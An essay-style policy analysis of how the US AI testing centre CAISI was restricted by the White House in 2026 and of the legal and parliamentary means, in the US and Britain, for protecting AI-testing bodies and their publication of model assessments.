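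In May the Commerce Department took down without explanation the notice of CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, attributes the decision to White House officials who were still working on the June executive order. The agreements probably survived, since sources told Transformer in July that CAISI was testing frontier models as before.

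The same Wall Street Journal article is the main source for the halt in publication. Its anonymous sources said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied this in the statement the article quotes, which said the whole administration was working closely together and Cairncross was doing excellent work.

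Some of CAISI's work continued during the halt. On 17 July it published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), nine days after finishing the work. Six days later it published a joint study with AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both reports assess Chinese models and use American ones mainly for comparison. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance on handling incidents with AI agents, which CAISI and two security agencies issued in October. By December CAISI was also asking for comments on a draft guide to uplift studies, according to NIST.

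The Associated Press therefore overstated the case in November when it said the centre had stopped publishing its research. The gap is in assessments of American models, and it began before June. The joint pre-release tests that NIST lists among CAISI's work date from when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Since then CAISI has described some faults in American products, such as the weaknesses it found in OpenAI's agent in 2025, but most of its published assessments have been of Chinese models. The June instruction may have kept fewer reports from the public than a reader of the headlines would think, but it still established that White House officials could stop a report.

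CAISI played only a small part in the Commerce Department's June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technology, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. It cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of them from CAISI. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

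Fall left on 20 July, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that he had resigned, and an unnamed department official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department gave no reason for his departure (Quartz, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the department said it expected to name a successor within weeks. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

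By then its staff were also answering to the White House. In October the broadcaster CNA relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

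An informal arrangement is difficult to oversee because there may be no order for a committee to request. Oversight also depends on whom the staff report to. Kratsios and Cairncross hold Senate-confirmed posts, and officials in such posts regularly testify. The new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy across government, reports to the president and the chief of staff. Presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest aides need not testify at all.

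### The case for closer control

Some people welcome the move towards the White House because it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money than its $10 million a year. The decision on export controls supports their view, because CAISI had people who understood the models but was too far from the decision to affect it much. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving CAISI's leaders closer to the White House.

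AISI's experience in Britain also suggests that closeness to the executive can help. AISI is now part of the prime minister's department, and its warning letter reached Burnham directly and became public within days. Transformer notes that the documents released with OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That difference may be due more to AISI's larger staff than to its connections.

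There is also a democratic argument for executive control, because the president, unlike the testers, is elected. If a model could help a hostile state attack the power grid, someone accountable to voters should decide how to respond. This is a good reason for elected leaders to set an institute's priorities and act on its results. It is a much weaker reason for them to control the results, because voters cannot judge whether the president used the evidence well if they cannot see it. Members of Congress are also elected, and they need the same evidence.

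The reported reason for this pause in publication was the executive order, and officials had finished the order's testing framework by August. A president might reasonably pause publication for a few weeks while agencies decide which findings to classify, but that was not the reported reason here.

### Why the companies defended CAISI

OpenAI's support is evidence that CAISI does useful work, but the company also had reason to prefer CAISI to the likely alternative, testing by national-security officials. Those officials might have considered a model too risky and slowed its release, whereas CAISI has no power to slow a release and already had good relations with the developers. OpenAI may sincerely value the centre and also want a more lenient examiner.

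Industry influence can also reach an institute through the executive. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was the president's AI adviser until earlier in the year, warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow deployment. If officials silence a tester after hearing such arguments, it is hard to tell whether the industry or the executive was responsible.

An institute's silence can also benefit companies, because an institute that cannot publish its findings cannot correct a developer that quotes them selectively. During the dispute over its models, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have agreed, but the public heard their verdict from the company they were testing.

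On the public record, the executive did more than the industry to restrict CAISI in 2026. The White House also reportedly made a request about AISI's access, which suggests that it may have restricted a foreign institute too. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because quiet deference to a company doesn't leave traces the way dismissing a director does. Publication is therefore more important, since outsiders have few other ways to detect deference.

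### What Congress asked and what it heard back

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the specific justification for removing both directors, deleting the notice of the agreements and blocking the assessments (Khanna, 2026). He asked for an answer by 1 September. The letter is inconsistent about Fall's departure, using "resigned" in one paragraph and "ousted" in a later question.

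Khanna also complained about omissions from the remaining reports. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited reporting that its latest evaluations no longer included those results. Officials can easily defend such an omission by citing the words "as appropriate", which is a good reason to keep that phrase out of a statute.

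The Commerce Department does not appear to have replied publicly. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the department had already gone nearly two years without formally answering any of her oversight requests or producing a single document. She set a new deadline of 6 November. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) does not mention CAISI, but the committee has the main responsibility for it.

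The five Democratic senators who wrote in August about access to advanced models asked for information and also argued that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

### Can Congress protect the director?

The obvious protection, a law that lets the government dismiss CAISI's director only for a serious failing, became much harder to rely on in June 2026. That month, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled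 a 1935 precedent and leaves similar protections at dozens of agencies in doubt.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history. An AI testing centre founded in 2023 would be very unlikely to qualify for the same exception.

There may be a different argument for limiting the removal of CAISI's director. Under H.R. 9363 the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would probably count at most as an "inferior officer", meaning one who works under a more senior appointee. The Supreme Court had twice allowed Congress to limit the removal of some such officers, and *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress still can. CAISI also has none of the executive powers that the court described, which were making binding rules, judging cases and suing private parties.

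That argument would weaken if Congress let CAISI compel companies to hand over models, because the centre would then be using legal force against private parties. American legislators may therefore have to choose between giving the tester that power and protecting its head from dismissal by the president. They could also split the work between a tester with some protection and a regulator whose head the president could dismiss.

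A fixed term does little by itself to protect an official from dismissal. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, and the Senate confirmed Erika McEntarfer to the post by 86 votes to 8 in January 2024. President Trump dismissed her on 1 August 2025, hours after the bureau reported weak hiring and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. He accused her of rigging the figures but offered no evidence.

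Her term did not prevent her removal, but the bureau's publication timetable protected its figures. The next jobs report, also weak, came out on schedule five weeks later. CAISI has no such timetable, so when officials told it to stop publishing, nobody outside could tell which reports were missing.

### What Congress can still require

Congress could still require Senate confirmation for CAISI's director, as it can even for inferior officers. Senators could then refuse to approve a director who would not promise to publish. Confirmation would also limit how long the post could go without a permanent holder. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally allows an acting official to fill a Senate-confirmed post for 210 days. Counted from Fall's departure, that period would have ended in mid-February 2027, or later if the president had nominated someone. The limit does not apply to CAISI's directorship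 because the post does not require Senate confirmation. The Senate confirmed Raman only to run NIST.

A duty to publish would probably survive a court challenge more easily than a rule protecting the director from removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Congress could require the institute to publish a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days of a model's release and send any classified part to the relevant committees. A president could still overuse classification, and members of Congress often struggle to get courts to hear complaints about missed deadlines, but the public would know when a report was late.

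Congress can also try to stop officials from editing what it receives. The National Transportation Safety Board must send Congress its budget requests and legislative proposals when it sends them to the president, and the law bars other officials from requiring approval first. A similar clause would let CAISI's director write to the science and commerce committees without asking the secretary of commerce. The Justice Department has argued since the 1980s that such clauses intrude on the president's authority, so an administration might ignore one.

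The Congressional Research Service also suggests voting rules for agencies run by boards. For AI testing, a law could make publication automatic unless board members from both parties voted to withhold a report. If the president dismissed the opposition's members, nobody could block publication. The rule would also slow decisions, including some about urgent dangers.

An office that tests AI models would be most secure outside the executive branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that someone whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a testing office within the GAO could test models and advise members of Congress but could not regulate. It would also have to persuade companies to give it access, and they might see less benefit in helping Congress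 than in helping the agencies that buy their products.

### British ways to protect a watchdog

Parliament faces no equivalent of *Slaughter*, because no court could strike down an act protecting AISI's director from dismissal. The difficulty is getting ministers to give up control.

Since 2008 select committees have held pre-appointment hearings with the government's choice for certain public posts, mostly at regulators and watchdogs. Ministers can ignore the committee's conclusion, as they did in 2009, when a committee declined to endorse Maggie Atkinson as children's commissioner, and in 2016, when another rejected Amanda Spielman as chief inspector of schools. But a poor hearing can end a candidacy. Janet Finch withdrew in 2011 after members questioned whether she would be independent enough to chair the UK Statistics Authority. The hearings generally do not cover people who run units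 inside departments, such as AISI's director.

Parliament has stronger arrangements for a few bodies whose findings can embarrass the government:

| Body | Who chooses its head | Who can dismiss the head |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | The government | The government |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | The chancellor, if the Treasury Committee consents | The chancellor, if the Treasury Committee consents |
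| National Audit Office | The Commons, on a motion from the prime minister that the Public Accounts Committee's chair has agreed | Both Houses, by asking the monarch |

The Office for Budget Responsibility is the closer model for AISI, because it works with the government daily and still publishes forecasts that ministers dislike. Giving the business committee a similar veto would at least have required ministers to justify a dismissal like Burns's beforehand.

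The UK Statistics Authority, set up by a 2007 act to oversee official figures, shows how a body can answer directly to Parliament and not to a minister. In September 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, publicly accused Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, of misusing a figure about Britain's payments to the European Union. In July 2017, the Office for National Statistics stopped showing ministers its figures before publication. AISI could not fully adopt that rule, since ministers may need to act on a dangerous finding before it is published. An act could give them a fixed number of days to object and require them to tell a committee when they did.

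A watchdog that reports to Parliament might lose some influence, because a prime minister may listen more readily to their own advisers. Ministers could keep a small advisory team and have a more independent body run the tests and publish the results, though both would then need scarce specialists.

### Letters, subpoenas and the new Congress

Khanna, Lofgren and the five senators all belonged to the minority in 2026, so they could write letters but not issue subpoenas. A 1928 law does let any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an agency, but the courts have never settled whether members can enforce such a request.

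British committees depend less on which party controls the chamber. Liam Byrne and Chi Onwurah, who pressed ministers hardest about AISI and Matt Clifford, belong to the governing Labour Party. The whole House of Commons has elected most committee chairs since 2010, so party managers cannot simply replace a chair who criticises the government. But even an independent-minded chair needs the House's support to force ministers to answer.

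Political scientists have disagreed about how much party control affects investigations. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that major investigations of the executive between 1946 and 1990 were about as common when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. Later studies used broader measures. David Parker and Matthew Dull's *Divided We Quarrel* (2009) found that investigations from 1947 to 2004 were more frequent and more intensive under divided government, though the effect varied by party and period. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's *Investigating the President* (2016) found that investigations tend to lower a president's approval rating. This gives the opposition a reason to investigate and the president's party a reason not to.

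Democrats take control of both chambers and their subpoena power on 3 January 2027. CAISI will have to compete for their attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes members on their plans. Hakeem Jeffries promises a wide-ranging investigation of Lutnick's department, but its subject is the department's dealings with the chip company Nvidia. A dispute about a famous company and China will get more press coverage than one about a laboratory's unpublished reports.

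Subpoenas can also be slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after the administration had changed. If the Commerce Department withheld CAISI's unpublished assessments for as long, most of the models they cover would be obsolete before members of Congress read them.

The new majority will be able to apply pressure more quickly, because the department needs money every year and its senior nominees need Senate votes. It could ask what the June instruction to stop publishing said, who gave it and why, and which reports it delayed. It would probably find some Republican support if it began with the missing work on Chinese models, since Republicans on the science committee have already voted to write CAISI into law. The administration could more easily dismiss inquiries aimed mainly at embarrassing the president,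 and the other party would have little reason to continue them when control next changes.
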